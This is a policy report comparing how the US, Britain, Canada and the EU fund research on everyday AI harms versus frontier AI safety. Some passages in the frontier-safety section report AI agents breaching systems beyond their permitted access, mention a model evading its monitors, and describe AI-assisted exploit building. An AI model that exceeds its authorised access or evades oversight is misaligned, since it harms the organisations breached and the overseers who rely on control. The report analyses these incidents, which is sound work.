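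The NSF went further in April 2026 and announced that it would close its Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences Directorate in the 2027 financial year. The directorate awards about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in these fields, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*. The lawsuit alleges that since the announcement, the NSF has stopped inviting applications for basic social science and reassigned almost all of the directorate's staff.

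The closure matters for research on everyday AI harms because the questions that laboratories cannot answer mostly belong to social science, such as whether a safe word protects families from voice-cloning scams or what officials do with a fraud score. The computer science directorate could pay for such studies, but its reviewers are used to judging new algorithms.

A White House spokesperson defended the decision in May by contrasting the "hard sciences", which produce new technology, with "ideologically-driven 'social sciences'". A government can reasonably favour engineering when money is short. Calling a whole group of disciplines ideological is much harder to defend when the group includes economics and experimental psychology, and the administration has not explained the charge.

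Researchers' associations and two college instructors sued in November to stop the directorate's closure. They cannot easily use the argument that won in *Thakur*, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that the government may end a whole programme. They rely instead on the law that created the NSF, which directs it to support the social sciences, and on the rule that an agency must consider the consequences of its decisions. The NSF has had no permanent director since Panchanathan left, and its acting head, Brian Stone, is due to retire at the end of 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which gives the directorate's defenders a better chance of passing a spending law that keeps it open.

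### What survives

Most of the technical research that the Federation of American Scientists counted falls outside the subjects that the NSF singled out. In the years when trustworthy AI had its largest share, robustness, privacy and interpretability made up roughly 13 of its 15 percentage points. The NSF names AI as one of the administration's priorities, and computer scientists can probably still get funding to make models leak less personal data, which would reduce one everyday harm. Fairness research is more vulnerable to cuts because of its vocabulary, and the policy against combating misinformation directly affects work on deepfakes and online deception.

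Federal agencies cancelled more than $900 million in grants to the University of California in the first seven months of 2025, and almost all of that money has been restored, according to CalMatters. The Supreme Court case involved only a small part of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026) puts the disputed NSF and humanities grants at about $150 million, while CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* gives the government's figure of about $59 million left to spend. Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency settled separately and agreed to restore $19 million.

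A project does not always recover when its funding is restored. The NSF published advice for universities whose lead researcher had left in the meantime and for projects that had fallen far behind. Researchers who survey the same people over time cannot go back and collect the data they missed.

New applicants have less protection than researchers who already hold grants. The NSF can return a proposal that does not fit its priorities without completing the review, sometimes after outside scientists have written their assessments. The rulings on cancelled grants do not give applicants a right to new ones. If the sociologist with the hiring audit applied today, she could describe her subject as "differences in pass rates" instead of "discrimination", but she would still need a part of the NSF that funds sociology.

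## What do Britain, Canada and the European Union pay for?

In February 2025, two months before the NSF began cancelling grants, the British government announced that its AI safety institute would not focus on bias. British researchers can still get public money to study discrimination, mostly from the research councils, but the government spends far more on AI security. Canada's AI safety programme is small, but it supports the kind of misinformation research the NSF now avoids. The European Union pays for larger projects, including some on biased hiring software, and splits each one among partners in several countries.

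### The British institute's change of remit

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to test the most advanced models. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four evaluation priorities: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased outputs, manipulation and systemic discrimination. DSIT expected to study some of these impacts after systems were released, from records of use and incident reports. It classed large-scale disinformation as misuse. In its launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

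Ministers gave some of these subjects less weight from the start. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at the same time, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the agenda mainly to misuse and loss of control. The government thought existing processes were the best way to deal with misinformation, bias and lost jobs.

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. His department announced in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said in the same release that its work "won't change".

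Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the public expects such an organisation to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons, attack computer systems, commit fraud or sexually abuse children. He added that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not benefit from AI without reducing the risks. He said his department was dealing with bias separately, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that an AI system is safe and trustworthy.

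On the same day, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in the written statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The phrase may reflect a worry like the American one, that a state body would be ruling on contested political questions, but Kyle did not elaborate.

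A DSIT spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". The box headed "Evaluation priorities" contradicts this, at least for bias. It would be more defensible to say that the institute had promised work on bias and done little of it. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start.

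Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that the government might not address a range of harms it had earlier promised to tackle through the agency. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought that inaction could turn the public against AI. This objection addressed Kyle's own argument, which rested on public confidence.

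Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency depend on each other, and that if the government stops asking what data companies train their models on, the biggest internet platforms will decide alone what data to use. The institute never had power over those decisions, because it tests models and advises ministers but does not regulate companies or decide which models they release. Britain could still lose information about training data through the change.

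### The programme the minister named

Birtwistle also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address bias outside the institute. In response, Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, whose record is public.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge stopped taking applications on 13 December 2023, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023). Kyle cited it 14 months later, in February 2025, and it ended the following month. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the total funding at just over £465,000 for four projects, an average of about £116,000 each. The Open University, one of the winners, says there were 75 submissions. DSIT's account of the findings, published in December 2025, mentions no second round.

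The four projects were closer to real use than most of the fairness papers at AI conferences. Coefficient Systems, a company, ran a paired audit directly on software that screens CVs. It asked language models to write sets of eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, then asked nine models to rank each set for four jobs. It repeated each ranking 200 times, for 7,200 rankings in total.

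The models were biased by race and sex, and which groups they favoured depended on the job. One favoured black candidates and women for a job in human resources, and Asian candidates and men for a job in software engineering. An employer who averaged over all its vacancies could therefore find almost no gap, even if the model was treating people unfairly in each one. Coefficient also reviewed the products that employers buy, but the project provides less evidence about these because outsiders could not examine many of them.

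The Open University studied a system it already used, which predicts which students need help and alerts their tutors. In focus groups, tutors generally trusted the alerts, but their training and judgement kept them from following the predictions blindly. King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that it worked less well for patients with short records, such as younger people and emergency admissions. Women were also under-represented among the cardiac arrests in its training data. The team redesigned the model. Clinicians agreed with the new version's predictions in about 90% of test cases, but only a later study in the wards could show whether more women survive.

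The Alan Turing Institute's team tested a model that rates the mood of financial news and found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, although a strongly positive sentence or a large number could sway the model's rating. These results hardly fit DSIT's statement that every project had detected some bias.

Kyle attached no sum to his other example, AI assurance. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, advised the four teams. Both regulators say AI remains a concern, but neither mentions paying for research. The equality commission plans to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk, and the data regulator is working on automated decisions. Both can challenge an unlawful system and demand information that no grant holder could get.

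### What the research councils pay for

The larger sums come from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils. It funds Responsible AI UK, a programme that the University of Southampton leads. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* gives the budget as £31 million over four years. King's College London is a partner, and its *Responsible AI UK* describes a five-year programme. The programme started in 2023, so it will end in 2027 or 2028.

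Its three biggest projects received about £3.5 million each, thirty times the average award in the Fairness Innovation Challenge:

- A team led by Marion Oswald at Northumbria University studies AI in policing and the courts. Oswald's concern is that a tool's output in one part of the justice system can change somebody's life in another part, and she expects a miscarriage of justice sooner or later. The Dutch childcare affair went wrong in a similar way.
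- Maria Liakata's team at Queen Mary University of London works on the limits of language models in medicine and law. British judges may already use them to summarise cases.
- Simone Stumpf's team at the University of Glasgow is building tools that let people with no background in AI audit a system for bias and invented facts.

The newer grants are much smaller. In January 2026, Responsible AI UK (RAI UK, 2026) announced 11 projects that share just under £200,000, or about £18,000 each. One looks at AI-made extremist images and another at whether AI could widen the gender pay gap. Grants of that size can pay for a short collaboration but not a large paired audit. By then, UKRI's contribution had grown to £35 million, and RAI UK had put a little over £17 million of it into projects.

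A second programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), belongs to the arts and humanities council. UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors* gives its planned budget as £15.9 million from 2022 to 2028. BRAID and RAI UK together have a budget of £51 million, but much of it does not go to research on everyday harms, because "responsible AI" also covers research on using AI well. BRAID spent £3.5 million on three projects about the creative industries and the environment. *BRAID to launch new funding calls on Thursday 3 September* (Pirie, 2026) describes new research fellowships, commissions for artists, and a competition to make Edinburgh's festivals more accessible to deaf people. RAI UK likewise supports a study of voice software that could save hospital staff paperwork.

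UKRI's plans are similarly vague. According to the OECD's *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), AI is UKRI's largest targeted investment area for 2026 to 2030, with more than £1.6 billion in funding. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of six priorities. The strategy includes work on reducing bias but doesn't mention misinformation. It doesn't divide the money among the priorities, so the share for research on harms is unclear. For comparison, RAI UK's whole budget equals about 2% of the £1.6 billion, and UKRI is putting up to £60 million into two laboratories for fundamental AI research.

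In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 AI-related social science projects funded by UKRI. They studied how researchers use AI as a method, for instance to analyse text, so the total does not show how many projects study AI's effects on people. They found that attention to privacy, fairness and transparency was growing but uneven.

The Alan Turing Institute, another public body, has moved in the same direction as the AI Security Institute. It is a charity and the national institute for AI, and it receives £100 million from the government. Kyle told it to prioritise defence and threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not (BBC, *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*). Staff complained to the charity regulator that the institute might collapse. In October 2025 the institute launched a programme centred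 on defence, national security, health and the environment (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). Eight months earlier Kyle had pointed to a fairness competition in which the institute ran one of the four projects.

Kyle's claim that others were covering bias is therefore best supported by the research councils' funding, which his letter did not mention, and least supported by the competition it mentioned. But the councils' funding did not replace the institute's work, because RAI UK and BRAID already existed in November 2023, when DSIT named them as programmes the institute would build on.

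### What the institute does about everyday harm

The institute's grants cover more than its minister's description suggests. In October 2024, under its old name, it opened a scheme for research on "systemic AI safety", or protecting the services and infrastructure that use AI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* listed deepfakes and misinformation among the subjects. The first phase was worth £4 million of a promised £8.5 million.

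Over 300 applicants competed for 20 grants of up to £200,000. AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the selection. Two bodies within UKRI ran the assessment, in which more than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel then judged merit and likely impact, and the institute made the final choice. These are some of the winners:

| Project | Organisations | Everyday harm |
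|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | False content that could inflame public disorder |
| AI agents for checking the truth of information | Oxford, McGill and Mila | Misinformation |
| Working out where a photograph was taken | Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology | Loss of privacy |
| AI in smart wearable devices | Glasgow and Edinburgh | Loss of privacy |
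| AI safety at work | Queen Mary University of London | Risks to workers |
| AI in the public sector | Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin | Risks from AI in council decisions |

The privacy project on photographs deals with harms such as stalking. A stalker could give an AI system a picture from somebody's social media page and learn which street it shows. No project title mentions discrimination.

The institute announced the winners under its new name, but applications had closed in November 2024, before the name changed, so the scheme is weak evidence about the new remit. By mid-2025 the AI Security Institute's *Grants* listed the scheme as closed and mentioned no second phase.

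*Navigating the uncharted*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, introduces a team on societal resilience. The team's four priorities are fraud and crime, emotional dependence on chatbots, overreliance on AI in critical decisions, and instability in financial markets. It also wants to monitor AI's effects on information and jobs. The institute has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and published them in *Science*.

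The institute supports research on fraud and emotional dependence, which are among the harms that AI conferences have neglected. Of the everyday harms, it gives the least support to work on discrimination, which the conferences study most. But discrimination researchers don't get everything they need elsewhere. As the conference papers showed, few of them get to study a deployed system, and a government institute might have helped them gain access.

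The resilience team funds outside work through the Challenge Fund, which is worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Applicants send a short outline, and shortlisted applicants develop a full proposal with one of the institute's researchers. The published timetable takes about two or three months in total, much less than a typical research council's. The institute can influence a project before awarding the money, so the scheme is less arm's-length than the systemic grants were.

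Security research is funded on a different scale. The UK AI Safety Institute's Alignment Project gave £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, an average of £450,000 each, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of this, and Canada's AI safety institute also took part.

In October 2026 the government announced a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). It includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, more than three times RAI UK's whole budget. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* lists the rest, including £165 million for a biosecurity laboratory and countermeasures against pathogens, £130 million for cybersecurity,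 and £23 million to study AI's economic impact. No item on the list is for research on discrimination or misinformation. Some of the money will still protect people from everyday harm, since cyberattacks also affect hospitals and small businesses.

### Canada

Canada's government created and funds the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but an independent charity, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), runs the research programme. In March 2026 CIFAR announced eight projects that bring the social sciences and humanities into AI safety. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, gives the total as just over a million Canadian dollars, or roughly £500,000. This is about the same amount as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded half as many projects.

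One project will run experiments in English and French to test how well AI can correct people's false beliefs, and will use the results to improve open-source fact-checking tools. Two team members work at Cornell University in the United States, where the NSF's policy on combating misinformation could rule out funding for such a project.

Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will study how chatbots persuade voters. Earlier experiments found that a single conversation with a chatbot can change what people believe. Sevi and Mekik will survey a representative sample of voters several times, comparing those who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with those who talk to it once. This gives their study a comparison group, which the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT lacked. They also want to separate the effect of a growing relationship with the chatbot from the effect of messages tailored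 to the person. If a chatbot persuades mainly through familiarity, rules against personalised political messages would do little to limit its influence.

Another project concerns Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves. Researchers at the University of British Columbia and First Nations University are working with a member of the Secwepemc Nation and a technology company to write and test rules that a community can use to oversee AI. The rules combine the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources with the Great Law of Peace, the constitution of the Haudenosaunee confederacy. Few Western lists of AI harms cover Indigenous data sovereignty in much detail, and researchers could not do this work with public datasets alone because it requires the community's agreement.

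Two more projects test safeguards against manipulation. One examines AI systems that might sway public consultations, and the other looks at chatbots whose apparent empathy leads patients or doctors to trust them too much. The remaining three are more theoretical or technical. They cover certifying AI for professional work, combining people's preferences, and teaching models about social institutions. None is mainly about fraud or hiring.

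Canadian sociologists would more likely apply to the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC). Its *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026) reports that the council awarded over C$115 million to AI-related projects from 2020 to 2024, or about C$23 million a year. Some of that clearly went to research on harm, such as Jacquelyn Burkell's work on bias and accountability at Western University and Sean O'Brady's work at McMaster University on how automated management changes customer service jobs. Other grants support work on how businesses can introduce AI and win their employees' trust. SSHRC therefore spent less than this total on research on harm, but it does not report how much less.

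SSHRC links this research to AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy, which combines responsible governance with wider use of AI and investment in talent and infrastructure. SSHRC does not say how much Canada will spend on studying harm under the strategy.

### The European Union

The European Union funds research mainly through Horizon Europe, which began with a budget of about €95 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission writes the calls for proposals in consultation with national governments, and independent experts score the applications. Applicants usually need partners in at least three countries. Britain and Canada have both joined parts of the programme, so their researchers can take part.

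An early Horizon call on gender, race and other biases in AI funded FINDHR, led by Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, and BIAS, led by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Both study discrimination by recruitment software. Another call, on using AI against disinformation, funded projects including vera.ai and AI4TRUST, which develop tools to help journalists and fact-checkers recognise manipulated media and false claims. These projects ran for three years or more and received a few million euros each. That is in the same range as RAI UK's largest projects, although a dozen or more partners may share the money.

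The commission thus paid openly for research that the NSF's new policy discourages. EU law also gives researchers some access to data from the largest online platforms. This helps them study disinformation but would not give them access to an employer's hiring records.

### Comparing the funders

| Programme | Everyday harms it covers | Public money | Who picks the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, systemic grants | Disinformation, privacy, risks at work | £4 million (first phase) | The institute, from a list that outside experts had assessed |
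| AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | Fraud, emotional dependence, among security subjects | £5 million | The institute |
| Responsible AI UK | Policing, medicine, law, bias | £35 million | A university-led programme with UKRI money |
| CIFAR projects, March 2026 | Misinformation, persuasion, Indigenous data | Just over C$1 million | A charity with federal money |
| SSHRC | Bias, work, privacy, among all AI subjects | Over C$115 million, 2020–2024 | A research council |
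| Horizon Europe | Discrimination in hiring, disinformation | A few million euros per project | Independent experts, within the commission's calls |

The sums measure different things. SSHRC's total includes research on adopting AI, CIFAR's covers a single funding round, and the British figures are budgets for several years. None of the three governments publishes a total for everyday AI harm, so ranking them by generosity would mostly reflect what each one chose to count.

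The choice of funder has a clearer effect on how fast priorities can change. Kyle changed the British institute's direction in a conference speech and pressed the Turing Institute to change by threatening its grant. RAI UK continued its projects on policing and bias. Reviewers and multi-year budgets slow down a minister who dislikes a subject, but they don't guarantee protection, as researchers with NSF grants found.

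A sociologist planning a hiring audit could seek funding in all three places. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would probably turn her down, but she could wait for a suitable call from the research councils. In Canada, she could apply to the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC). In the European Union, she would first need partners in two other countries, but a budget of that size could pay for thousands of matched applications.

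## Why concentrate safety work on the most capable models?

Britain spends far more on AI security than on research into discrimination or misinformation. Many AI safety researchers, and some economists, would defend that balance. They have five main arguments, which don't depend on one another.

### The worst outcomes are larger and may be irreversible

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by a group of AI researchers, makes the case for concentrating safety work on the most capable models. Companies are moving toward general-purpose systems that act on their own and pursue goals. The paper lists risks including large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control.

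People can at least partly correct many everyday harms. A bank can refund a scam victim, and the Dutch government is compensating parents it wrongly accused. But nobody could compensate the people killed in an AI-aided pandemic, and if people permanently lost control of AI systems, they could not try again with better rules.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output (GDP) per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over the period gives about 5% of GDP a year. Jones's model also accounts for how well the spending works. In most of its scenarios,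 spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if one gives no weight to future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year.

Jones does not think catastrophe is inevitable, but he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, taken together. They reject one common argument from longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future should be a leading moral priority, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today and a democratic government could not adopt it.

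Recent incidents suggest that part of the danger is already present, because capable agents have crossed boundaries that people meant to enforce. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These cases are weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows how many small breaches to expect for each disaster.

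Even when the stakes are large, spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk. Jones's 5% of GDP is the value of completely removing a 1% risk. Removing a tenth of that risk would be worth about 0.5% of GDP. The 1% is an assumption, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ enormously.

There is some evidence that the risk will be hard to reduce. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, questioned 24 experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts had little optimism about most of the measures, and they grew more sceptical with each round. They were rating laws and policies and might have thought better of laboratory research, but people would still have to adopt its findings.

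Another objection is about who decides how much AI risk is acceptable. Governments have not agreed on tolerable levels, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that deciding how much harm to human life to accept calls for democratic deliberation. Public agencies do already use economists' price for a life, but voters have never had a chance to apply it to AI.

### Few people work on the worst risks

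The first researchers on a problem can choose the most promising questions, so an extra grant usually achieves more in a neglected field than in a crowded one. Supporters of frontier safety research often point to how little money it gets.

For every $400 spent each year on advancing AI capabilities, philanthropists spend about $1 on safety and security research, according to *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a paper the Paris Peace Forum prepared with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Almost none of that dollar goes to research on how AI changes cyberattacks.

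Other figures suggest that the ratio of 1 to 400 is of the right order. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. One four-hundredth of that is about $270 million. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that American foundations have given several hundred million dollars to AI work over five years. If the total was $500 million, they gave an average of $100 million a year, and the ratio would be closer to 1 to 1,100. But private investment includes start-ups that only build products on existing models, and leaving those out would narrow the gap. "One to several hundred" is therefore safer than exactly 1 to 400.

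The ratio also covers only philanthropy. It omits what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which they don't fully disclose, and what governments spend through schemes such as Britain's Alignment Project. So it does not compare all safety spending with all capabilities spending.

The field is fragile because it has few donors. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees lost their support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the slow progress in checking AI systems a market failure that philanthropy is too small to fix, and wants federal money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier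 models for the US government. That is less than a thousandth of private investment in AI in 2024.

These comparisons are all with spending on making AI more capable, so they show that safety research is small beside the industry. A funder choosing between frontier safety and everyday harms needs to compare those two. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, the two areas had about the same number by 2025, and only about 1% of the frontier safety papers dealt with the dangers closest to catastrophe. Neglect is therefore a much stronger argument for funding research on those dangers than for funding frontier safety as a whole.

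The Paris Peace Forum thinks the main problem in its field is how funders divide the money. It found that AI safety and cybersecurity researchers work separately, with different donors, tests and career paths. Sending more money through the same channels would not bring the two groups together.

### One fix can protect many products

Companies build thousands of products by adapting a small number of large general-purpose models, called foundation models. If a developer fixes a fault in one of these models, the fix can reach every product built on that model. The Federation of American Scientists urged the NSF to prioritize projects that make foundation models safer.

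Suppose 10,000 employers run hiring filters on five models, and each model marks down applicants with career breaks. Persuading five developers to retrain their models would be far cheaper than auditing every employer. Similarly, when OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to respond better to distressed users, no user had to install anything.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* points out that attackers can manipulate frontier systems into unintended actions, and that the systems produce convincing falsehoods. Hospitals, banks and armed forces all want to use these systems, so better protection against either problem would help all three.

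The argument depends on fixes still working after a company puts the model into its own product. That is doubtful for bias. The models that Coefficient Systems tested on CVs favoured different groups for different jobs, so a correction that works for software engineers might do nothing for human resources staff. Developers also cannot update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Some harmful systems, like the Dutch childcare score, contain no frontier model to fix.

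Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) gives another reason to look beyond the model. He expects fairly regular, medium-sized AI accidents, and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which arise because the parts of a complex system affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Two well-behaved agents at different firms could still disrupt a market together. Jackson's remedies are mostly for the organisations that use AI. A firm can limit an agent's permissions and cap the number of orders it may place in an hour, and an electricity company can keep a way to run the grid by hand. These measures would work whichever model was at fault, even if its developers had ignored every safety finding.

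Several donors to Jackson's centre at RAND, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), are also leading funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Undue influence seems less likely in this case because Jackson argues for attention to medium-sized accidents.

### Rare abilities soon become cheap

Once one company has shown that an AI system can do something, others can usually reproduce it for less. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models how dangerous abilities spread this way. Each actor weighs the value of an ability against the cost of getting it. As hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls, and more actors find the ability worth having. A government that wants to keep it from them has to watch more and more people, even if its policy never changes.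 Research on frontier models could therefore give early warning of what ordinary criminals will have later.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how early the warning would be. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Another of its estimates is three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, since developers can train on public questions, even by accident.

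The lag may not keep shrinking. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI industry, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. But the LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Anthropic, which sells closed models and benefits from a wider gap, argues that the US could secure a lead of 12–24 months over China by enforcing chip export controls more strictly and stopping distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

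The most worrying evidence is about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month, some of which had gone unnoticed for over 20 years. A year earlier, only a few states and specialised groups could do such work. National AI institutes estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models follow the same path four months behind, they can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best closed models can, or about a quarter as long if they are nine months behind. In either case, anyone with a downloaded model could do much more than they could a year before.

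Cheaper models can already do real damage. Developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* presented a test in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used published fixes to build attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

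Criminals are using AI in similar ways. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the regulator's total does not show how many.

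The same British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This seriously weakens the case for concentrating money on the models. If hospitals can stop most attacks by updating their software, the next grant might do more good by helping them update faster.

Sytsma reaches the compatible conclusion that export controls and similar tools only buy time, which governments should use to protect the scarce inputs needed to turn an ability into a harm. In biology, for example, an attacker needs laboratory materials as well as instructions. Controls on those inputs may keep working after the models have become impossible to contain.

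Frontier research still has a part in this, because defenders have to know which attack is coming. A researcher who applies for a typical public grant when a new ability appears will wait most of a year for the money. By then, on all but the longest of these estimates, an open-weight model will probably have the ability too. Only people who already have funding and access can use the whole warning period.

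### Regulators already cover discrimination, privacy and fraud

The British government relied on this argument when it set the agenda of its 2023 AI safety summit. The argument is that extra safety money would add more at the frontier than on everyday harms, because law and regulators already deal with everyday harms and no body has comparable experience or powers at the frontier. RAND's 24 experts support the claim that the frontier lacks such a body. Their answers led RAND to conclude that comprehensive federal action on catastrophic AI risk is unlikely soon, and that progress may depend on state governments and voluntary measures.

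The first premise is true of the law as written. Discrimination and fraud are illegal in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and European regulators can fine organisations that misuse personal data. But a regulator needs evidence before it can act, and rejected job applicants rarely have any. The Dutch regulator judged the childcare score discriminatory only after the system had harmed thousands of families. Fraud law may also not apply to the maker of a voice-cloning app.

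Regulation can make research on everyday harms more valuable. If an audit finds that hiring software rejects qualified women, an equality regulator can demand the employer's records and take the employer to court. A researcher who finds that a frontier model sometimes evades its monitors may have nobody to tell except its developer. The existence of a regulator is therefore a stronger reason to spend less on new legal powers for everyday harms than to spend less on research into them.

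### Dividing a budget

A funder can put size, probability and neglect into one formula:

Value of the next pound = expected loss × the fraction of that loss the next pound prevents

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the damage. For a common harm, it is the yearly loss. The fraction of this loss that research prevents measures tractability, or how easily research can reduce the harm. Neglect matters because the first pounds spent in a field usually prevent more harm than later ones.

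Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause £5 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is £5 billion a year. Suppose also that a type of fraud costs £1 billion a year. Spending the next £10 million on research would cut either the risk of catastrophe by 1% or the fraud by 2%, for one year. The fraud research would save £20 million, or £2 for each pound spent. The catastrophe research would save an expected £50 million, or £5 for each pound, despite the smaller percentage reduction.

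The rest of the table changes one number at a time:

| Case | Chance per year | Expected yearly loss | Fraction the next £10 million prevents | Value per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Certain | £1 billion | 2% | £2.00 |
| Catastrophe, starting numbers | 1 in 1,000 | £5 billion | 1% | £5.00 |
| Catastrophe, less likely | 1 in 10,000 | £500 million | 1% | £0.50 |
| Catastrophe, equal to fraud | 1 in 2,500 | £2 billion | 1% | £2.00 |
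| Catastrophe, harder to prevent | 1 in 1,000 | £5 billion | 0.1% | £0.50 |
| Catastrophe, equal to fraud | 1 in 1,000 | £5 billion | 0.4% | £2.00 |

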